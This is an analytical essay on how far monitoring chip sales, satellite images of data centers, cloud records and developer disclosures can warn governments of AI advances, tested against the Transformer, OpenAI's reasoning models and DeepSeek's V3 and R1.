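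The public evidence about GPT-6 is consistent with this but indirect. *GPT 6*, a collection of statements about the model, quotes OpenAI's chief executive as saying in March 2026 that the company was training what he hoped would be the world's best model, probably GPT-6, at its new site in Abilene, Texas. In September, Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reported that GPT-6 Astra led its capability index with 166 points, compared with 150 for GPT-5 thirteen months earlier. The index has risen at about the same pace since 2024. Neither the site nor the score shows how much compute the final run took, or how OpenAI divided it between pretraining and post-training.

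### Why reinforcement learning needs a capable model

Defenders of the realization premise can reply that these gains took little compute only because developers had already trained a strong base model. In reinforcement learning, a model that fails every attempt at a task learns nothing from them, because all the attempts get the same score. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people at AI laboratories and their suppliers for *An FAQ on reinforcement learning environments* (2026). Several interviewees wanted tasks that the model already solves at least 2 or 3 percent of the time, or at least once in 64 or 128 attempts.

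This favours better models. A model that solves a task 2 percent of the time has a 73 percent chance of at least one success in 64 attempts, while a model that solves it once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.6 percent chance. The stronger model therefore gets something to learn from more than 100 times as often. Developers can help a weaker model by starting with easier tasks, after which tasks that were too hard may become learnable, but this takes more training and more tasks.

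Anson Ho suspects that reasoning training would have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2. Davidson and colleagues found a similar pattern in older techniques: small versions of Toolformer struggled to learn to use tools, and step-by-step reasoning helped large models more than small ones. Forethought adds that reinforcement learning on small models levels off at much lower performance, but calls the evidence only suggestive. No study has measured how the compute-equivalent gain of reasoning training changes with the compute used for pretraining.

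Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, came closer than most. They applied the same reinforcement learning to Qwen2.5 models with between 0.5 billion and 72 billion parameters, using about 50,000 maths problems. Larger models started with fewer errors and also learned faster. The rate at which errors fell with compute followed

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀/N),

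where N is the number of parameters, K_max is the highest possible rate, and N₀ is the size at which a model learns at half that rate. The formula implies that extra size matters a great deal for small models and much less for large ones. Beyond 32 billion parameters, the advantage began to level off. At equal compute, the 32-billion model was even ahead of the 72-billion one at first, because each training step cost less and it could take more of them.

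So a model needs to be large enough for reinforcement learning to work well, but it may not need to be the largest available. Tan and colleagues also found that the choice of base model matters apart from its size. Meta's Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters reached about 50 percent on the final test, while the Qwen model of similar size reached about 59 percent. Among the Qwen models, reinforcement learning helped mostly with mathematics. Scores on programming and science hardly improved, and the larger models got worse at logic puzzles.

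### Scaling curves for reinforcement learning

Besides a capable base model, reinforcement learning may need a lot of compute of its own. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, studied this with more than 400,000 hours of chip time. They fitted an S-shaped curve to each training method:

improvement = (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B).

Here R₀ is the model's starting score, A is the ceiling the score approaches, and C is the compute used for reinforcement learning. C_mid is the compute needed for half of the possible improvement, and B sets how steeply the score rises.

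Methods differ in their ceilings as well as their speed, so the method that does better in a small test can do worse in a large one. Suppose two methods both have B equal to 2. The first can raise a model's score by at most 30 percentage points and gets halfway there after 1,000 chip-hours. The second can raise it by at most 40 points but takes 3,000 chip-hours to get halfway. After 2,000 chip-hours, the first has gained 24 points and the second 12. After 20,000, the first has levelled off at 30 points and the second has reached 39.

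Khatri and colleagues found that training on smaller batches of problems gave better results early on but levelled off sooner, while letting the model write longer solutions slowed its progress at first but raised the performance it could eventually reach. The size of the base model also mattered. A larger mixture-of-experts model needed only a sixth as much reinforcement-learning compute as an 8-billion-parameter model to surpass that model's final performance, though this comparison excludes pretraining compute.

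These results support the realization premise but give only limited support to the discovery premise. The same curves let researchers judge a method before doing a full run. Khatri and colleagues fitted a curve to the first 50,000 chip-hours of one run and correctly predicted its performance at 100,000. They usually predicted only about twice as far as they had measured, a much smaller extrapolation than researchers make in pretraining. Even so, the study's 400,000 chip-hours amount to about 170 chips running for 100 days, so a group with a small cluster could have done all of it unnoticed.

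Extrapolating further may be possible in some settings. In *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026) trained agents to play two computer games and used small runs to predict results at up to 100 times the compute. Raw game scores were too erratic to predict, so they gave the agents chess-style ratings by comparing their results on the same levels. In one game, however, the best network size did not rise steadily with compute, and they argue that not every task will have a scaling law. Their networks were not language models, so the result is mainly a warning that small tests of reinforcement learning can mislead.

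The shape of the curve also helps developers with less compute. If B is about 2, as Khatri and colleagues found for their best method, a developer gets half of the possible improvement at C_mid, 90 percent at three times that compute and 99 percent at ten times. A laboratory with a tenth of its rival's compute could therefore get about half the improvement if both started from the same base model.

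### The growing cost of reinforcement learning

Leading companies now use more compute after pretraining than the low amounts reported in the 2023 survey. Khatri and colleagues report that reinforcement learning for DeepSeek-R1-Zero took 3.75 percent as much compute as its pretraining, already several times the typical share in the survey. OpenAI increased its reinforcement-learning compute more than tenfold from o1 to o3, and xAI made a similar increase from Grok 3 to Grok 4. In January 2026, Kourabi and Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that the laboratories were focused on scaling up reinforcement learning and credited it with major gains.

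Developers also have to buy or build the tasks. A reinforcement learning environment is a simulated workplace, such as a code repository or a copy of a shopping website, with tasks and a program that grades the model's work. According to Barber and Denain, most tasks cost between $200 and $2,000, and a faithful copy of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000. They cite a September 2025 press report that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. By comparison, OpenAI's R&D compute was projected to cost about $19 billion in 2026, roughly double the 2025 figure.

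Developers also pay for the compute to train on the tasks, which one supplier estimates at about $2,400 per task. A company that spent $1 billion on tasks at $2,000 each would have 500,000 of them, and training on them all would take $1.2 billion of compute. That would rent about 40,000 H100s for a year at $3.44 an hour, the 2024 price mentioned earlier. Reinforcement learning on this scale needs a cluster as large as those used for frontier pretraining, and outsiders could see it.

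These figures show what leading companies spend, which may be more than a follower needs. Epoch AI thinks that reinforcement learning has probably become much more compute-efficient since o1 and o3, though it stresses that the data are limited. Tan and colleagues also found that, with the total amount of training held fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times worked about as well as using new ones, although 100 repetitions did harm. An organisation that could not afford hundreds of thousands of tasks might therefore make substantial progress with a few thousand good ones, at least in a single subject.

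### Starting from a released model

The reply's strongest point is that post-training needs a capable base model, which takes a large cluster to produce. But the organisation doing the post-training does not have to own that cluster. Some companies publish the parameters of their models, and anyone with enough chips can train these open-weight models further, as Tan and colleagues did. Since January 2026, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's capability index.

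Further training can take relatively little compute. Moonshot pretrained Kimi K2, an open-weight model, with about 3 × 10^24 FLOP by the estimate given earlier. Reinforcement learning with 3.75 percent of that compute would take 100 H100s about a month. If reinforcement learning used as much compute as pretraining, 1,000 H100s could finish in about three months while drawing little more than a megawatt. Much of reinforcement learning is spent generating attempts, which uses chips less efficiently than pretraining does, so the number of chips needed could be several times higher, though still far below the 29,000 in the earlier example of a frontier run.

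Whether post-training continues to need little compute therefore matters less for visibility than it might seem. Post-training at the frontier now takes a large share of a huge compute budget, but it runs on clusters that outsiders already watch. Someone who starts from a smaller released model can do even compute-intensive post-training in a data center that few people would notice.

What such an organisation could achieve is less certain. Ho and Berg's tenfold gain came from adding reasoning to models that had none. Many released models have already had reasoning training, so more of it would probably add less. Companies with far more compute can also download the same model and improve it. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. To take the lead in general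 ability, a small developer would need a post-training method that its richer competitors had missed, and no published study shows that such a method exists.

A specific ability is easier to reach. The measured gains are largest where developers train directly for a task and can check the answers automatically, as in mathematics and programming. A state that wanted a model to find software vulnerabilities could download a strong existing model, train it on thousands of known flaws and test each attempt by running the code. Most of the compute would go into pretraining, which a company, perhaps in another country, would have finished before the state began.

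## What compute monitoring shows, tested on past advances

An outside government can learn about a rival's AI compute from chip sales, images of data centers, cloud companies' customer records and developers' disclosures. Spies and intercepted messages can add to this, but any warning they provide comes from spying rather than from compute monitoring. The table shows what each of the four open sources offered in late 2026.

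| Source | What it reveals | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales and export licences | Total compute, and usually the first buyer | Unlicensed purchases, resale, current use |
| Satellite images and power supply | Place, size, construction dates, probable chip type | Many smaller sites, often the user, the work being done |
| Cloud customer records | Who rents how many chips, and for how long | Chips the user owns, the method being run |
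| Developers' own reports | Methods, and sometimes training compute | Whatever the developer keeps secret |

### Chip sales and export licences

Sales figures are the best guide to a country's total compute, because a handful of companies design nearly all advanced AI chips. Analysts multiply the number of chips each company makes by the performance of one chip. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) uses this method and projects that Huawei, China's leading chip designer, will produce roughly 1/25 as much total compute as Nvidia.

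Export licences also identify buyers. Since January 2026, the US Commerce Department has considered sales of chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case. Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* lists the conditions, which include independent testing in the United States and checks on the customer and on remote access.

Licences cover only sales for which someone applied for one. In May 2025, the US government said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, which had set licensing requirements for AI chips worldwide. A year later, Quartz (2026) reported concerns that Chinese companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy advanced Nvidia chips without the required licences. The Commerce Department said these requirements had applied since 2023 and issued guidance to clarify them. According to NTD's *US Takes Step to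 Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms*, it is unclear how many chips companies exported in the meantime, and the guidance did not require data centers to stop using those chips.

Even complete sales records would cover chips only up to delivery, so they would not show whether the buyer was training a model, serving customers or leaving the chips in a warehouse.

### Satellite images and power supply

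A large AI data center is hard to disguise from above. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes three features that together distinguish one from a warehouse or factory: cooling equipment with large fans, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Because the electricity that chips use turns into heat, researchers can estimate the power of the computers from the cooling equipment and then the number of chips from the power:

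computer power = number of cooling units × capacity of each / cooling overhead

number of chips = computer power / power per chip, including its share of the other equipment.

The cooling overhead allows for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google site in Omaha, seven cooling towers implied a capacity of 210.5 megawatts, which almost exactly matched the figure in a permit document. Epoch AI expects about 80 percent of its power estimates to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value.

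The same approach works in China. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* follows a campus in Inner Mongolia where builders began clearing land in October 2023. The first AI building was operating by June 2025, with computing capacity equal to about 19,000 H100s. An observer therefore had about 20 months' notice before the first chips were running. By August 2026, the campus had the equivalent of 81,000 H100s and 170 megawatts of power for its computers. Researchers judged which buildings were running from signs such as the blur of turning fans, water vapour above the cooling towers and parked cars.

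The images don't show which chips are inside, so Epoch AI infers the type from what Huawei is likely to have, which affects the result considerably. 170 megawatts could run about 120,000 H100s, based on the power figures given earlier and an allowance for networking and other equipment. The estimate of 81,000 is lower because Huawei's chips do less computation with the same electricity.

Coverage is also incomplete. Epoch AI estimates that its database included 46 percent of the world's AI compute in early December 2026, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. Most of the sites in the database are in the United States, and many data centers below 100 megawatts are missing. Some Amazon buildings hold tens of thousands of chips without obvious cooling fans outside, though Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips use more power.

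Other researchers have mapped China more fully. In June 2025, the intelligence company Strider and a Washington research group published the addresses, capacity and operators of 207 Chinese AI data centers, including one about 30 yards under water (reported in The Washington Times, 2025). But in *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom*, Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi (2026) found that published estimates of China's total data center capacity differ by a factor of 15. Those estimates cover data centers of every kind, so the uncertainty about AI chips may be smaller.

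The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends satellite images as an independent check on permits and company statements. The images are less useful for identifying who is using a data center. AI companies often rent computing power from other firms under secret agreements, and the largest Chinese tenant leases about a fifth of China's data center capacity. Images also reveal less when training is spread over several sites.

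### Cloud customer records

Cloud companies have billing records that show which customers rent their chips, but governments usually don't have these records. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* (2026) concludes that researchers have a reasonably good idea of how much physical compute China makes and buys, but not of how much it rents. It adds that no cloud provider is known to share this figure with the public or the US government. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that the government can't know how China uses compute unless providers have to identify their customers.

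American law used to leave this activity largely unregulated. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 that its export rules did not cover providing computing power through the cloud, and it repeated this view in 2014, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

The licensing rule of 19 November 2026 changed this. It covers compute supplied to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, which applies to a single data center or a group linked into one system. A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number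 of bits in each value it works with. An H100 performs about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives 15,832 units, so the threshold equals about 760 H100s. Data centers that already supplied more than this have until mid-February 2027 to obtain a licence.

The rule should give the US government a much better list of large Chinese customers abroad, but the list will be incomplete because the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies (Stan, 2026, *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*). BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to prevent companies from getting around existing restrictions on American technology, which is a different purpose from providing warning. If the rule succeeds, Chinese developers will rent fewer chips abroad and depend more on data centers in China, whose customer records the United States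 cannot demand.

A licence application or an invoice can show that a customer rented 5,000 chips for two months, but not what the customer ran on them.

### What developers disclose

Of these sources, only developers' own reports regularly describe methods. Chinese companies have published a great deal, including their model designs and sometimes the chip-hours they used. But each company decides what to publish and when, and has reasons to understate its chip-hours. A low figure makes its engineers look efficient and may also help it avoid questions about how it obtained its chips.

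Outsiders sometimes learn more from leaks. In 2026, a leaked transcript revealed what DeepSeek's founder had said about the company's computing infrastructure and Huawei's AI systems. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* compared his remarks with technical papers and supply-chain data to judge which were plausible. Almost two years after DeepSeek became famous, analysts were still trying to work out what the company could do with its chips.

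Published papers are the most informative source on methods, but a state that wanted to keep a method secret would tell its developers not to publish. A government monitoring that state would therefore lose this source first.

### New methods on existing clusters

An observer with only the other three sources faces the problem described earlier, that a breakthrough can happen on existing clusters. Epoch AI notes that the same data centers may run experiments, train models and serve users.

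If all the chips at Horinger could work on one job at 40 percent of full speed, they would complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 36 days. An analyst who bought a new image every week would get five pictures of the data center during the run. They would show its fans turning, but the fans would have been turning before the run began, so they wouldn't reveal when it started. The useful warning came during the 20 months of construction, and it would have been the same whether or not anyone later found a new method.

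Pruet and colleagues propose measuring "Compute Mobilization Latency", the time between a government's decision to use computing power for a national purpose and that power becoming available. A state that could take over its companies' clusters within days might begin a very large run soon after its researchers confirmed a method, whereas one that first had to build a data center would give others a year or more to notice.

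If a company redirected many chips from serving customers to training, its users might notice slower answers or tighter limits. But a popular product or a late chip delivery can have the same effect. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 5 percent chance that a breakthrough has happened, and that such a slowdown is twice as likely after a breakthrough as without one. Seeing the slowdown should raise the analyst's estimate to a little under 10 percent, which is hardly enough for a government to act on.

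### What known capacity rules out

Knowing a rival's computing capacity still lets an analyst set an upper limit on what the rival could have done. The chips at Horinger could perform about 10^27 FLOP in a year at 40 percent of full speed. If someone claimed that the campus had trained a model with 10^28 FLOP in that time, an analyst could reject the claim without a source inside Huawei. Horinger is one of China's largest AI data centers, yet Cottier and Bye (2026) estimate in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap* that it has about 7 percent of the compute of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. A method that helped only at the scale of Colossus 2 would be of little use at Horinger.

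This limit applies to operations, but governments worry about capabilities. In spring 2025, RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones within the year, even though the United States owned far more and better chips, and that the American advantage in compute would matter more for economic change and technological leadership than for comparisons between single models. Because the compute needed for a given capability keeps falling, a limit that was reassuring one year may not be the next. An analyst calculating the limit also has to include rented and unlicensed chips, which are the hardest to count.

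Capacity data may be more useful for deciding where to look. An intelligence agency can't follow every AI researcher in China, but few organisations have enough chips for a large training run. The agency can read those organisations' papers, test their models and try to recruit people who work there. Compute data would then show which organisations to watch, but the agency would have to rely on other sources for warning of an advance. This approach works best for methods that need scale, and poorly for an idea that a small team can both find and use on a few servers.

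### Three past advances

We can test the warning step by asking what an observer could have known about past advances, and when. The Transformer, the first reasoning models, and DeepSeek's V3 and R1 are among the best-documented cases.

| Advance | When the idea became public | Large-scale use | Compute for that use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | June 2017 | GPT-3, May 2020 | About 3 × 10^23 FLOP |
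| Reasoning models | No single date; press reports from November 2023 | OpenAI's o1, September 2024 | Not published |
| DeepSeek-V3 | Main design published January to May 2024 | December 2024 | About 3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Training algorithm published February 2024 | January 2025 | About 10^23 FLOP, on top of V3 |

Compute monitoring would not have detected the Transformer in 2017, because its inventors trained it on one machine. The idea became known because Google published it.

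Signs of large-scale use came two to three years later. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in July 2019, and in May 2020 it announced a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics chips, built for OpenAI. OpenAI published its GPT-3 paper nine days later. A machine of that size could have trained GPT-3 in about ten days at 30 percent of full speed. Someone who tracked the investment and the hardware had almost a year's notice that OpenAI was preparing for much larger models, which is roughly what the realization premise predicts. But if Google and OpenAI had kept the Transformer secret, the supercomputer would not have revealed it. An analyst in 2020 might have guessed that OpenAI was training a very large LSTM and expected a much weaker model.

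With reasoning models, much less time passed between the idea and its use. In November 2023, Reuters reported that some OpenAI researchers saw promise in an internal project called Q*, which could solve school-level maths problems. In July 2024, Reuters described a reasoning project called Strawberry, and OpenAI released o1 two months later. These reports relied on people and documents from inside the company. Compute data could hardly have revealed the work, because reasoning training took little extra compute and OpenAI already had the chips.

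The US government had a better source than the press. Katrina Mulligan, who works on OpenAI's ties with military and intelligence officials, said in June 2025 that her team had spoken to senior officials before the release. According to The Washington Times, the officials heard that OpenAI put its lead over other laboratories at between four and six months. No foreign government could count on a briefing like this, and the United States could not expect one from a Chinese company.

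DeepSeek caught up with OpenAI after five months, which was close to OpenAI's own estimate of its lead. According to Mulligan, the surprise for OpenAI was that the first laboratory to reproduce its reasoning breakthrough was Chinese.

### DeepSeek as an intelligence case

Of these cases, DeepSeek is closest to the scenario that worries Western governments. It was a company in a rival state with limited access to chips, and its results surprised officials. It also published enough for outsiders to reconstruct much of what happened.

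DeepSeek's technical report on V3, from December 2024, lists 2.788 million chip-hours of training on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower connections between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. The company used 2,048 of them, so the training would take about 57 days. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip-hour, it would cost $5.6 million, which many people took for the whole cost of the model. According to the report, that figure excludes earlier research and experiments.

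DeepSeek's published figures for V3 are consistent with each other. V3 uses 37 billion parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which implies about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. The chips had to run at about a third of full speed to perform that many operations in the stated time, which is typical for a large training run. So there is no obvious sign that DeepSeek understated the final run, though this check can't reveal failed runs or the compute used for experiments.

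The run would have been hard for an outsider to notice. By the power figures used earlier, 2,048 chips draw about 2.6 megawatts, far less than the data centers that satellite analysts usually study. R1 was even harder to notice. DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, the experimental model that preceded it, on 512 H800s for 198 hours, or just over eight days. The company published these figures only in September 2025, eight months after it released R1.

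The cloud rule of November 2026 would have made only part of this visible, even if DeepSeek had rented its chips abroad. A data center supplying a Chinese company with 2,048 H800s, the number used to pretrain a leading Chinese model in 2024, would exceed the licence threshold almost threefold. One supplying 512, the number used for the reinforcement learning that turned that model into a reasoning model, would be below the threshold unless other Chinese customers made up the difference.

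DeepSeek's stock of chips was much easier to learn about than its training runs. Its parent company, the hedge fund High-Flyer, built a cluster of about 10,000 A100s, the generation before the H100, before the United States restricted their sale to China in 2022. In May 2023, the Chinese business site 36Kr reported that High-Flyer was one of at most five companies in China with over 10,000 graphics chips. The others were large technology companies. DeepSeek described the A100 cluster in a paper in August 2024. SemiAnalysis estimated in January 2025 that DeepSeek had access to about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, including weaker versions.

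These figures are the best evidence for using compute to decide where to look. Nineteen months before V3 appeared, an analyst who ranked Chinese companies by their chips would have found a hedge fund near the top and had good reason to ask what it was doing. But the same figures were nearly useless for predicting V3. Its final run needed only 4 percent of the chips in SemiAnalysis's estimate, so DeepSeek had enough hardware to train it, or several models like it, under almost any assumption about its chip stock.

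Other signs came from outside the data centers. The Cipher Brief points to Chinese articles from 2023 about DeepSeek's ambition to build human-level AI and about its large new office. It adds that Hangzhou, where DeepSeek is based, offered AI developers up to 250 million yuan (about $34 million) a year in compute vouchers, about six times the stated cost of V3's training run. The article suggests that analysts who followed Chinese AI policy would have known to watch companies from the city.

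This argument relies heavily on hindsight, a limitation acknowledged in the article. Many Chinese start-ups had ambitious founders, new offices and support from a city government, and most of them did not produce a leading model. To judge whether these signs were useful, we would need to know how many other companies an analyst would have flagged for the same reasons, and The Cipher Brief does not include that count.

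DeepSeek's papers were a stronger sign. In January 2024 it published its mixture-of-experts design, in February the reinforcement learning algorithm it later used for R1, and in May a model called V2 that combined most of the design features of V3. On 20 November 2024, ten weeks after OpenAI released the first version of o1, DeepSeek released a preview of its own reasoning model. A specialist who read these papers and tried the preview could have expected a strong reasoning model from DeepSeek before it released R1.

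Information was available, so if the intelligence agencies failed, it was probably because nobody worked out what it meant or because the conclusion didn't reach senior officials. The Cipher Brief leans towards this explanation and partly blames rules that make it hard for intelligence analysts to talk to American technology companies. The agencies' assessments remain secret, so it is also possible that someone gave a warning that officials ignored or forgot.

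The size of the advance is also debatable. Dario Amodei of Anthropic argued in January 2025 that V3 was roughly in line with existing cost trends for a good new model, and that the novelty was that a Chinese company got there first. Amodei competes with DeepSeek and favours export controls, so he had reasons to play the achievement down, but Mulligan's account of R1 is similar. On this reading, the Americans had a fair idea of when someone would catch up but were wrong about who it would be. A ranking of companies by compute could have helped them avoid that mistake, since it would have included DeepSeek.

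### The June 2026 warning

Eighteen months after V3, intelligence agencies again appear to have underestimated foreign developers. In June 2026, the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was months rather than years away. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* linked the warning to the rise of Chinese and Japanese models, which had neared the American frontier faster than the agencies had anticipated.

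Fugu Ultra, a system from the Tokyo company Sakana AI, is a difficult case for compute monitoring. It passes work to publicly available models, including those of American laboratories, and Sakana says this lets it reach the level of Anthropic's Mythos. Most of the compute behind such a system belongs to the companies that trained the models, so monitoring Japan's data centers would reveal little about what Sakana could do.

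An agency that had forecast capability from each company's compute would also have expected a larger gap between American and Chinese models. Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) and another Chinese developer combined. Yet one ranking placed Z.ai's GLM-5.2, which Axios names as the most discussed Chinese model, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.5, at about a fifth of the cost of use. Some Chinese developers may have narrowed the gap by distilling American models. Anthropic accused DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of this in February 2026, though Axios does not list Z.ai among the accused.

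The article is weak evidence about how the agencies work. It relies on unnamed officials and doesn't report what the agencies had expected, when they expected it, or whether they based their forecasts on compute. All of these models were also public. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, told Axios that China might well have better models that it keeps private. Estimates of Chinese compute can put an upper limit on the size of such models, but they can't show whether the models exist.

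These cases are too few to give a success rate for compute monitoring, and they are not a fair sample. People remember them because the advances mattered. A proper test would also include the large clusters that produced nothing unusual, since each could have caused a false alarm. Two of the three main cases are American, so they show what a foreign government might have learned about the United States, where companies talk to the press and announce new data centers. In every case the developer eventually chose to release a model or publish a paper, so the list cannot include any major advance that a state has kept secret.
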